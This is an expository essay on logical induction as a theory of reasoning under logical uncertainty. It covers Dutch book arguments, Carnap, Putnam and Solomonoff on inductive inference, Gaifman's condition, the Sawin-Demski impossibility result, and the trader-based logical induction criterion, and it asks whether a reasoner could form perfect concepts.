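# Logical induction as a model of reasoning under uncertainty, and whether it can form perfect concepts

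## Uncertainty about logical facts, and what a perfect concept would be

Logical induction is a formal theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, introduced the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). It draws on probability theory, mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and includes an algorithm for assigning the probabilities and theorems about how they behave in the long run. Those theorems can also be used to make precise the question of whether a reasoner that keeps learning could ever have a perfect concept.

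A computer with one input wire and one output wire can illustrate uncertainty about logical facts. Suppose the computer copies its input, which depends on a coin toss that nobody saw. An observer has to look at the coin to know the output. Now suppose the computer instead calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. An observer who has read and understood the whole program, but has not run it, still does not know the output, even though there is nothing left to observe.

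Garrabrant and colleagues call the uncertainty about the coin empirical and the uncertainty about the digit logical. Thinking in isolation will never reveal how the coin fell, but given enough time it will reveal the digit, because the digit already follows from what the observer knows. Most real situations mix the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme case, an agent that is certain of a complete mathematical description of its universe but unsure of most of what the description implies.

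People form graded opinions about logical facts. A chess player, for example, may trust a line of play without having checked every reply. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that no one has tested for divisibility, where a reasonable guess at the probability that N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a number of about 100 digits, that is roughly 1 in 230, which is plainly a better estimate than 9 in 10 even though nothing about the number is random.

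### Why a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure of a theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1, and P(A) stands for a reasoner's credence in the statement A. Yuan lists three conditions under which a set of credences counts as coherent:

- P(A) = 1 if A is trivially true.
- P(A) = P(B) if A and B are logically equivalent.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

These conditions imply an important rule, which is that if A implies B, P(A) can be no greater than P(B). When A implies B, "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the last condition, with the letters swapped, gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and P(B and not A) is never negative. In ordinary cases the rule is good sense, since nobody should be more confident that it is raining hard than that it is raining.

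The rule gives a strange result for the digit of pi. Let E be the statement that the 87,653rd digit is even, and suppose E is true.

1. The axioms of arithmetic settle every digit of pi, so for anyone who accepts them "1+1=2" implies E.
2. Therefore P(1+1=2) ≤ P(E), and since P(1+1=2) is 1, P(E) is 1 as well.

If E is false, the same two steps applied to "not E" give P(E) = 0. So a coherent reasoner cannot hold a credence of one half in E, however little work it has done on pi. The built-in assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. This idealisation is a problem because no program can satisfy it. *Embedded Agency* points out that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sound theory rich enough to describe computation.

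The mathematician I. J. Good discussed uncertainty about logical facts in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), using the proposition that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Before anyone has calculated the digit, it is natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability at about 1/10. Good conceded that his own theory, like most others, ruled this judgment out. He suggested replacing the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities with one that requires equal probabilities only if "you have seen" that the propositions are equivalent. A set of beliefs with a hidden contradiction then becomes unreasonable only when the contradiction is discovered.

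Good thought this mattered in practice because applied mathematicians constantly assume things they find very likely but have not proved. For instance, they assume a sequence is near its limit because its last three terms are close together. His repair permits such opinions but doesn't say which ones to hold. Someone who has not seen the proof can give the 7 a probability of 1/10 or 9/10 and satisfy the amended axiom either way. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about later proposals in this spirit, which relax the rule for implications until somebody has proved the implication but don't specify what the probabilities should be before then. They want a theory under which a good reasoner with no quick way to compute far-off digits gives about 10% to each claim "the nth digit is a 7" when n is large. They would distrust the methods of a reasoner that was almost sure, for no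 reason, that the digit at position 10<sup>100</sup> is a 9.

The standard rule for changing one's mind does not help either. Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of coherent credences, revise by conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the new credence in a statement S on learning E is the old credence in S given E. This equals P(S and E) divided by P(E). If E is a theorem, P(E) was already 1, so proving E leaves every credence unchanged.

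Mathematicians do learn from such discoveries. David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, gave an example in a comment on Yuan's article. A student is 50% confident in a formula she has worked out for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. Suppose the student thought it 10% likely that the formula was wrong but would pass this check anyway. A correct formula is bound to pass, so her credence that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and conditioning on the pass raises her confidence in the formula to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The calculation looks right, but a coherent student would not have assigned 0.6, because whether the formula passes the check is itself a logical fact and must get a credence of 0 or 1.

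### The bookie who knows one theorem more

An argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s makes it hard to drop coherence as a standard for limited reasoners. It ties credences to bets. If a reasoner's credence in A is q, the reasoner regards q dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that the digit is even and 0.6 that it is odd will pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the reasoner on its own, that together guarantee a loss.

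The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem behind the argument and its converse. The theorem is that a bookie can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability. The converse is that if someone's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument's conclusion is that credences ought to obey the axioms.

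Suppose a reasoner prices "even" and "odd" at 50 cents each, so that the prices add up to a dollar, as they should. A bookie runs the program overnight, finds that the digit is even, buys the "even" ticket for 50 cents and collects $1. Had the digit been odd, the bookie would have sold the same ticket and kept the 50 cents. In general, a reasoner who prices a logical truth at Q loses 1 − Q on each ticket sold, and the bookie can buy as many as the reasoner will sell. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookie can do this by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner does not. To be safe from every such bookie, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient.

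A bookie who had peeked at the coin would win money too, but that would not be a Dutch book, because the coin could have fallen the other way and the same bet would then have paid the reasoner. The digit of pi could not have been different, so on the classical definition the loss was certain, even though the reasoner could not have foreseen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that if a sure loss means a foreseeable one, a person may give positive credence to a necessary falsehood without exposing herself to a sure loss. It also notes that on the classical definition, a person who must post odds on a sentence she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood is certain to be exposed at 50%, whereas a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be correct. The classical definition is therefore a poor test of a limited reasoner, since it favours a blind guess over odds that honestly reflect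 her uncertainty.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, responds by changing which possibilities count. His example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and is asked about Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is a logical truth, but the student is surely not irrational to be unsure of it at first and to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, Pettigrew judges a person's bets only against the worlds that are "personally possible" for that person, meaning those the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. A world in which Peirce's Law fails is possible for the student until the table is finished, so the bookie is no longer guaranteed a profit in every world that counts. This removes the charge of irrationality, but it does not by itself favour 1/10 over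 9/10 for a digit of pi, since both remain open to someone who has ruled out nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues largely set aside the question of which possibilities count and restrict the bookie instead. They treat credences as market prices and require only that no efficiently computable betting strategy make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

### Three meanings of "perfect"

The discussion so far has been about belief in sentences, not concepts, and there is no agreed account of what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls them the building blocks of thoughts and describes three main views. Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. Some philosophers take it to be an ability, so that having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain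 inferences about them. Others hold that concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which could exist even if no one grasped them. On that last view, a person who counts 9 as prime has an imperfect grasp of the concept PRIME NUMBER, but the concept itself cannot be mistaken. In what follows, "a reasoner's concept" means the reasoner's own way of sorting things, whatever that consists of.

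A concept applies to some things and not to others, and the set of things it applies to is its extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains that for Frege, a logician, a concept is a function that takes any object and returns "true" or "false". The concept of being greater than 2, for example, returns "true" for 3 and "false" for 1. A reasoner's concept could then be perfect in the sense that its verdicts match the function in every case. A child who believes that the primes are the odd numbers above 1 is right about 3, 5 and 7 but wrong about 9.

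"Perfect" might also mean free of borderline cases. Frege required this too. Puryear, in *Frege on Vagueness and Ordinary Language*, quotes his demand that it "must be determinate for every object whether it falls under a concept or not". PRIME NUMBER meets this demand, but HEAP, like most everyday concepts, does not. Even when a concept has a sharp boundary, we may not know which side of it a thing falls on. An example is the set of positions at which pi has an even digit. Each position either belongs to the set or does not, and the definition fits on one line, but classifying every position correctly would take endless computation.

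That same set shows why a concept can be sharp, and a reasoner correct about every member, and the concept still be a bad one to have, since very little else follows from knowing that a position belongs to it. Someone who learns that an animal is a cat can infer a good deal about its diet, anatomy and likely behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as tools for organising information and making inferences, and by that measure the perfect concepts would be the ones that divide up the available information in the best way. A vague concept can do well by this measure. CAT has doubtful cases among hybrids and remote ancestors, but zoologists would be much worse off without it. Sam Eisenstat's recent theory of condensation attempts to define this kind of merit mathematically, and *Research directions in condensation* uses "almost perfect condensation" as a technical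 term.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss perfect concepts in any of these senses. Their theory has sentences and credences but no separate item that corresponds to a concept, so the question must be translated into those terms. This is simple for correctness. The concept PRIME NUMBER becomes an infinite list of sentences, "1 is prime", "2 is prime" and so on, and the test is whether the reasoner's credence in each goes to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Borderline cases are harder to translate, because the logic in which the sentences are written has only true and false. The organisation of information is harder still, because two reasoners could have the same credence in every sentence but organise what they know very differently, and their credences would not show which of them had the better concepts.

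## Earlier formal theories of induction and the results that limit them

The concept PRIME NUMBER can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 at position n if n is prime and a 0 if it is not. The string begins 0110101000. A reasoner who has seen the first ten digits and can predict all the rest has learned the concept's extension. From 1950 onwards, philosophers and mathematicians built several formal theories of this kind of prediction. They also proved that no such theory can have all the features people wanted, which is why logical induction lacks one of them.

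### Carnap's inductive logic and Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted a logic of partial support to complement the logic of proof. His inductive logic takes a hypothesis h and evidence e, both written in a simple formal language, and returns the degree to which e confirms h. A measure function m assigns every sentence a weight before any evidence arrives. The degree of confirmation is m(h and e) divided by m(e).

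The resulting probabilities depend on the choice of m. For objects that either have some property or lack it, the function Carnap preferred in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) gives equal weight to each possible number of objects with the property, then divides each weight equally among the arrangements that produce that number. Under this function, if s of the n objects seen so far have the property, the probability that the next one has it is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the first ten ravens seen are all black, the next is black with probability 11/12.

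Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no choice of m would be good enough. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the argument, in which Putnam set two conditions for an ideal method. It should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate, so that its probability for the correct next symbol rises above one half and stays there. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. To see that the conditions conflict, take any program P that reads a finite string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability that the next symbol is 1.

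1. Run P on the empty string. If its probability for 1 is above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Run P on the string written so far and choose the next symbol in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because P is computable and the only other step is comparing its probabilities with one half. But P never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half, so it never detects this computable pattern.

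Carnap's rule, for example, first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 3/5, so the next two symbols are 1 and 0, and the sequence keeps alternating. The pattern is simple, but Carnap's rule counts symbols and ignores their order, so it never does better than a coin toss. A better program would learn the alternation, but the same three steps would then produce a different sequence on which that program fails. So for every program that learns concepts from cases, there is a sharp concept whose extension a computer can generate but which the program never learns.

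Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that objects come in any order. For a language with an order, he would consider only laws "of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law like Putnam's example, that the prime-numbered positions are red. The restriction avoids the contradiction, since a program can learn every exact law of finite span. But it excludes PRIME NUMBER, which is a serious limitation for a theory of how reasoners learn concepts.

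Putnam thought a different method avoided the problem. A scientist can keep a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and use the first one that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist will eventually adopt it and never drop it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that the same difficulty then arises in supplying the hypotheses. No program can list all the computable patterns without also listing programs that never finish, so a complete supply would be uncomputable. A Bayesian with access to the same supply could do just as well. The limit therefore applies to every method of prediction, not only Carnap's.

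### Solomonoff's mixture of all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that detects every computable pattern. Given the bits seen so far, it outputs a probability for the next bit. Sterkenburg presents it as a Bayesian mixture in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

1. List the hypotheses μ<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every finite string of bits.
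2. Give each hypothesis a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. A hypothesis with a program ℓ bits long gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin ℓ times.
3. Let M(x), the mixture's probability for a string x, be the sum of every hypothesis's probability for x multiplied by its weight.
4. Predict that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

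So a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. As bits come in, the division in step 4 shifts weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted well.

The guarantee for this predictor uses a score called log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that came loses log<sub>2</sub>(1/p), so certainty in the right bit costs nothing and a probability of one half costs 1. The probabilities of successive bits multiply and their logarithms add, so the mixture's total loss on x is log<sub>2</sub>(1/M(x)). M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>μ<sub>i</sub>(x), so M(x) is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

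total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of μ<sub>i</sub> + ℓ.

The bound does not grow with the length of the sequence. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence exactly, the matching hypothesis loses nothing and the mixture loses at most 100 in total. The mixture can therefore give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. On Putnam's sequence, a computable predictor gives the correct bit a probability that low at every step.

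It follows that the mixture is not computable. If a program could list exactly the computable hypotheses, it could also calculate their mixture, and Putnam's argument would apply to the result. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous around 1970, therefore widened the class of hypotheses. He admitted programs that may stop producing output, so that the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. He also required only that a program can approximate each probability from below. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semimeasure. The mixture of all of them, the universal semimeasure, is itself in Levin's class, so that class does contain a best member.

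However, a prediction is one of these probabilities divided by another, and Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument applies to predictions too. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation for another 1 passes one half, writing a 0, and repeating. The approximation must eventually pass one half, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and the predictor is supposed to converge on every computable sequence. But the sequence we build is also computable, and the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often. So the predictions are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

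Unlike a computable predictor, the mixture converges on every computable pattern, with a fixed bound on its excess loss, but no one can actually use it. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the approximation somewhere, and any computable rule for stopping gives a computable predictor that fails on some computable sequence. The weights also depend on the programming language, and two languages can give the same string probabilities that differ by any factor. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the mixture's success, because the proof of convergence needs only that every hypothesis has a positive weight. However, program lengths do affect the size of the bound, which matters to a reasoner with limited time.

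The mixture also idealises the reasoner by assuming it knows what every program will output, however long the program runs. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the mixture as a model of good prediction for a logically omniscient reasoner, and ask that a reasoner without omniscience predict as well given enough time.

### Probabilities on sentences

A predictor of bits cannot directly express a general statement, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to give probabilities to such sentences. His theory starts with coherent probabilities for sentences about named objects, without "for every" or "there is", and extends them to every sentence in the language. The probability of "for every x, A(x)" is the limit of the probability of "A(0) and A(1) and ... and A(n)" as n grows. For "there is an x such that A(x)", "or" replaces "and".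 This rule is known as Gaifman's condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that it follows from the ordinary axioms of probability if every object has a name.

Gaifman's condition helps a reasoner learn general statements. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of "for every x, A(x)" given its first n instances is the probability of the general statement divided by the joint probability of those instances. As n grows, Gaifman's condition makes the denominator shrink towards the numerator, so the fraction approaches 1. The requirement that belief in a true general statement approach certainty in this way is called Gaifman inductivity.

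The calculation breaks down if the general statement starts with probability 0, as it does under Carnap's rule. After ten black ravens, the probability that the first thousand ravens are all black is only 11/1001, about 1%, and it falls to 0 as the number of ravens goes to infinity. A reasoner therefore also needs non-dogmatism, which means giving no statement probability 0 or 1 unless it has been proved or disproved.

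Marcus Hutter and others looked for a distribution with both features in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Their construction takes a list of all the sentences of a rich logic and assigns each a probability. It divides a probability of 1 between the first sentence and its negation, then divides each share between the second sentence and its negation, and so on down the list, giving nothing to impossible combinations. The probability of a sentence is the total share of the combinations that include it.

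Hutter and his co-authors found that Gaifman's condition conflicts with the strongest form of non-dogmatism, under which every consistent sentence gets a positive probability. For example, the addition rules x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 imply 0 + n = n for each particular number n, but they don't rule out another object, not named by any numeral, for which 0 + x = x fails. The sentence that combines the two rules with "there is an x for which 0 + x = x fails" is therefore consistent, but Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0 because no named number is an exception. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* instead requires a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some model where named objects are enough to distinguish any two different functions.

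A limited reasoner faces a more serious difficulty, which concerns distributions that obey Gaifman's condition and are certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Abram Demski explained it in an online discussion, begun by Laurent in 2013, of Hutter's *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*.

1. It gives the correct value, 1 or 0, to every statement that a computer can check, such as "10 is the sum of two primes".
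2. It also gives the correct value to "for every x, A(x)" when a computer can check each instance. If the statement is true, all its instances have probability 1, and so does their limit. If it is false, the counterexample refutes it.
3. The statements in step 2 now play the part of the checkable ones, and the same reasoning covers statements with two quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), then three, and so on.

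The distribution therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. Since some formula of arithmetic can define anything that a program approximates in the limit, no program can approximate the distribution, even with unlimited time.

In Laurent's discussion, Hutter described the distribution as a "theoretical gold standard" for induction and agreed that it is much further from being computable than Solomonoff's mixture. He still thought that any approximation must keep Gaifman's condition for hypotheses of practical interest, and knew of no other method that handled them correctly. This is a reasonable aim for selected hypotheses, but it leaves open how a limited reasoner should treat the rest.

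Dropping Gaifman's condition improves the position only slightly. Mercier and colleagues require certainty only about what the axioms prove. They go through all the sentences, accepting each one unless the axioms and the earlier choices refute it. This yields a coherent assignment of 1s and 0s that a program can approximate in the limit, and averaging several such assignments gives intermediate probabilities. They also prove a result that *Embedded Agency* points out, that no coherent distribution over arithmetic is computable outright. If one were, a program could go through the sentences, accepting either each sentence or its negation so that the probability of all its choices together stayed positive. Its choices would consistently answer every question of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

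Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that are computable only in the limit useless to finite beings, because no one ever knows how close the current approximation is to the limit. This objection applies to a logical inductor's limit beliefs too. But a logical inductor also has computable credences on every day before the limit, which is possible because those credences need not be fully coherent.

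### Attempts to relax logical omniscience

Philosophers had already looked for weaker standards of coherence. In 1967, Hacking proposed that a person's credences need to respect an implication only once the person has established it, and he weakened the Dutch book argument to match. Pettigrew later took up Hacking's "personally possible" worlds.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that a Bayesian should treat "A implies B" as a basic sentence, with no internal structure that the reasoner can see. A reasoner who knows only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" can then be 40% confident that a theory implies some observation, and can condition on discovering that it does. Garber connected the new sentence to its meaning with one rule, that B must have probability 1 given A and "A implies B". He wanted to solve what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which is to explain how a fact that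 everyone already knows can support a new theory.

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, in 1990 Ellery Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution and Garber's arguments. Like Hacking, he wanted a weaker Dutch book standard that a limited reasoner could meet. Mercier and colleagues write that they do not know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest letting the reasoner consider "impossible worlds" that contain contradictions, or keeping only a rule much like Garber's. Like Good's repair, such a rule does not determine what to believe before anyone has found the implication.

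### What Sawin and Demski proved

Gaifman inductivity on its own is easy to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who concludes that all ravens are black after seeing one black raven, and gives up the conclusion only if a raven of another colour appears. This method eventually settles on the right answer whether or not all ravens are black. A short program could treat every "for every x" statement with checkable instances in the same way. Inductivity is harder to achieve when the same credences must also be reasonable about more complicated statements, such as "for every number there is a larger prime".

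Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, and Demski wrote up a theorem about this after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013. MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the result for an agent whose credences meet some plausible coherence conditions, and whose credence in each true "for every x" statement goes to 1 as it sees more examples. In the limit, such an agent gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true statements of the form "for every x there is a y".

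A sentence about its own credence can produce this conflict. Suppose a program gives every sentence a credence each day, and each sentence's credence converges over time. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence S equivalent to "for every day there is a later day on which the credence in S is below 1/1000".

1. Suppose S is false. Then after some day d, the credence in S is never below 1/1000.
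2. "On every day after d, the credence in S is at least 1/1000" is then a true general statement, and a computer can check each instance. By Gaifman inductivity, the credence in it goes to 1.
3. That statement implies that S is false. Even a weak form of coherence then requires the credence in S to go to 0, which contradicts step 1.
4. So S is true, and its credence falls below 1/1000 again and again. Since the credence settles down, its limit is at most 1/1000.

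Any other threshold would also work, even one that shrinks. If S is instead equivalent to "for every d there is a day after d on which the credence in S is below 1/d", the same steps show that S is true and that its credence converges to 0. This violates non-dogmatism, because true axioms cannot disprove a true sentence.

The four conflicting desiderata are therefore computable approximation, non-dogmatism, a weak form of coherence in the limit, and Gaifman inductivity. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the first three and give up Gaifman inductivity. When a general statement is true but the axioms cannot prove it, a logical inductor's credence in it converges to a value below 1, even though its credence in each checkable instance goes to 1. This caution is defensible because the axioms allow for an exception among objects that no numeral names. But this means a logical inductor can learn to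 classify every number correctly under some concept and still never become certain of a true generalisation about those numbers.

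## The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 things that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited computing power. They designed their theory to achieve only two of them: a program can calculate the reasoner's credences, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They did not build in a logical inductor's other features separately. The logical induction criterion defines the Dutch book requirement precisely, using a supply of proved sentences, a set of possible worlds, a table of prices and a class of traders.

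### Proved sentences, worlds and prices

A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite set of sentences D<sub>n</sub> on each day n, keeping every sentence from the day before and possibly adding more. The process might be an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in at most n characters. The definition does not require the sentences to be true, so whether a reasoner meets the criterion depends on the deductive process. The useful cases are those in which the sentences published over time determine a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic.

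A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence in the language. The worlds that count on day n are those that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true. This is a weak requirement, because a sentence that begins with "for every" or "there is" counts as a unit with no internal structure. A world can make "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 3" both true until D<sub>n</sub> contains sentences that rule this out. The requirement is deliberately weak because a program can check, for any finite number of sentences, whether an assignment respects the connectives and agrees with D<sub>n</sub>, but no program can decide in general whether an assignment is consistent with arithmetic.

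A market is a table of prices with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Every price is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a program must be able to calculate it. P<sub>n</sub>(A) is both the price in dollars of a share in A on day n and the reasoner's credence in A on that day. The share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a table with 0.5 in every cell is also a market.

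Writing the credences in a table separates what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but have to count if the sum has several dozen 1s. The reasoner's current opinion about the long sum is the credence in today's column, and counting the 1s may change the credence in tomorrow's.

### Traders and their orders

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each, where a negative number means a sale. The formulas may use the price of any sentence on any day up to and including the current one. A trader can sell shares it does not own, collecting the price now and owing $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner sets the prices and must accept every order to buy or sell at those prices.

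If a trader buys x shares in A at price p, it gains x(1 − p) dollars in a world where A is true and loses xp dollars in a world where A is false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that compares A with "not not A", which has the same truth value in every world that counts. It buys P<sub>n</sub>(not not A) − P<sub>n</sub>(A) shares in A and sells the same number of shares in "not not A". If the prices are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for "not not A", the trader buys a tenth of a share at 50 cents and sells a tenth at 60 cents, which earns it 1 cent whether or not A is true. If A has the higher price, the formula is negative, so the trader sells A and buys "not not A".

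The formulas must be continuous functions of the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot make an order jump. They combine prices and fixed fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero.

This rule exists because today's prices have to be set to account for traders' orders, which themselves depend on today's prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at any other price. The trader profits at every price. At 49 cents, for example, the sentence is true and the trader gains 51 cents, while at 50 cents it is false and the trader gains 50 cents.

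A continuous version of this trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and buy 100 × (0.50 − price) shares in between, where a negative number means a sale. At 50 cents it does nothing. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between. The algorithm that produces a logical inductor works by finding such prices.

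### Exploitation

A trader's net worth on day n depends on the world. It is the cash from all its trades so far, including debts, plus the value of its shares in that world. Let T<sub>i</sub> stand for the trades on day i, and W(T<sub>1</sub> + ... + T<sub>n</sub>) for the total value of the first n days' trades in the world W. Garrabrant and colleagues collect these figures for every day and every world that is still consistent on that day:

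{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + ... + T<sub>n</sub>) : n = 1, 2, 3, ... and W is consistent with D<sub>n</sub> }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. "Bounded below" means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum, say $1,000, on any day and in any world still consistent on that day. "Not bounded above" means that, for any target, the trader's net worth exceeds it on some day in some world still consistent on that day.

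For example, let A be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 3". The deductive process has published "not both A and B" but has not settled either sentence. The market prices A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, but the two probabilities should add up to at most 1. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.30.

| World | Trader owes | Net worth after one day | Net worth after n days of the same trade |
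|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | $1 | $0.30 | $0.30 × n |
| A false, B true | $1 | $0.30 | $0.30 × n |
| Both false | $0 | $1.30 | $1.30 × n |

The trader would lose 70 cents in a world where both sentences are true, but such a world contradicts the published sentence. If the prices never change and the trader repeats the sale every day, it gains at least $30 after 100 days and at least $300 after 1,000. Its net worth is never negative and eventually exceeds any given amount, so it exploits the market, and it can do so without ever determining the digit.

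Suppose instead that the market makes this mistake only on the first day and then prices each sentence at 0.1. The trader keeps its 30 cents, or $1.30 if both sentences turn out false, but repeating the sale would no longer guarantee a profit. If the trader stops there, its net worth stays bounded above, so it has not exploited the market. A million days of the same mistake would still earn it at most $1.3 million. But a trader can exploit a mistake that recurs forever, even if the mistake shrinks. If the two prices add up to 1 + 1/2<sup>n</sup> on day n, a trader can sell 2<sup>n</sup> shares of each sentence and gain at least $1 every day.

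The trader can exploit the market even if the deductive process has not published "not both A and B" when trading starts. Suppose the process publishes the sentence on day 1,000. Until then, a world where A and B are both true is consistent with what the process has published, and in that world the trader loses 70 cents a day, or $699.30 by the end of day 999. The sentence published on day 1,000 rules out that world, so the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit and it still exploits the market. But if the process never publishes the sentence or anything that implies it, that world is never ruled out, the possible losses grow without limit, and the same trades do not count as exploitation.

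A trader can profit from sentences that the deductive process never proves or refutes. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "X or Y" but prove neither X nor Y. A trader buys ten shares in X at 20 cents each and ten in Y at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process publishes "X or Y", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

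A trader can exploit a market without profiting in every world. Suppose the process never refutes X, but the price of X is 50 cents on day 1 and halves every day after that. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total, however long it continues. In the worlds where X is true, the trader's shares are worth $1,000 after 1,000 days. This counts as exploitation even if nobody ever proves X, so in a market that satisfies the criterion, the price of an unrefuted sentence cannot fall towards zero this quickly.

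A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader is polynomial-time if a program can write its strategy for each day n in a number of steps that is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. This limit applies to writing the strategy, not to calculating the prices used in it. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor over that deductive process, and a computable one exists for every deductive process.

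### How the criterion weakens the Dutch book

| | Classic Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets against the reasoner | Anyone, including someone who knows every logical truth | Programs that write their strategies in polynomial time |
| Worlds that count | All logically possible worlds | All worlds consistent with the sentences published so far |
| Bets | A finite set | A sequence of trades that may go on forever |
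| What the reasoner must avoid | Any guaranteed loss | Giving a trader unlimited possible gains for limited possible losses |

The new criterion allows the bookie who finds out overnight that a digit of pi is even. A programmer can write that fact, or any finite list of facts, into a trader, which can then buy "even" every day. A reasoner that kept the price at 50 cents forever would lose without limit. But a reasoner that raises the price to $1 when the deductive process outputs the answer loses only a finite sum. Unlike the classic test, the criterion therefore does not count the earlier price of 50 cents as a fault.

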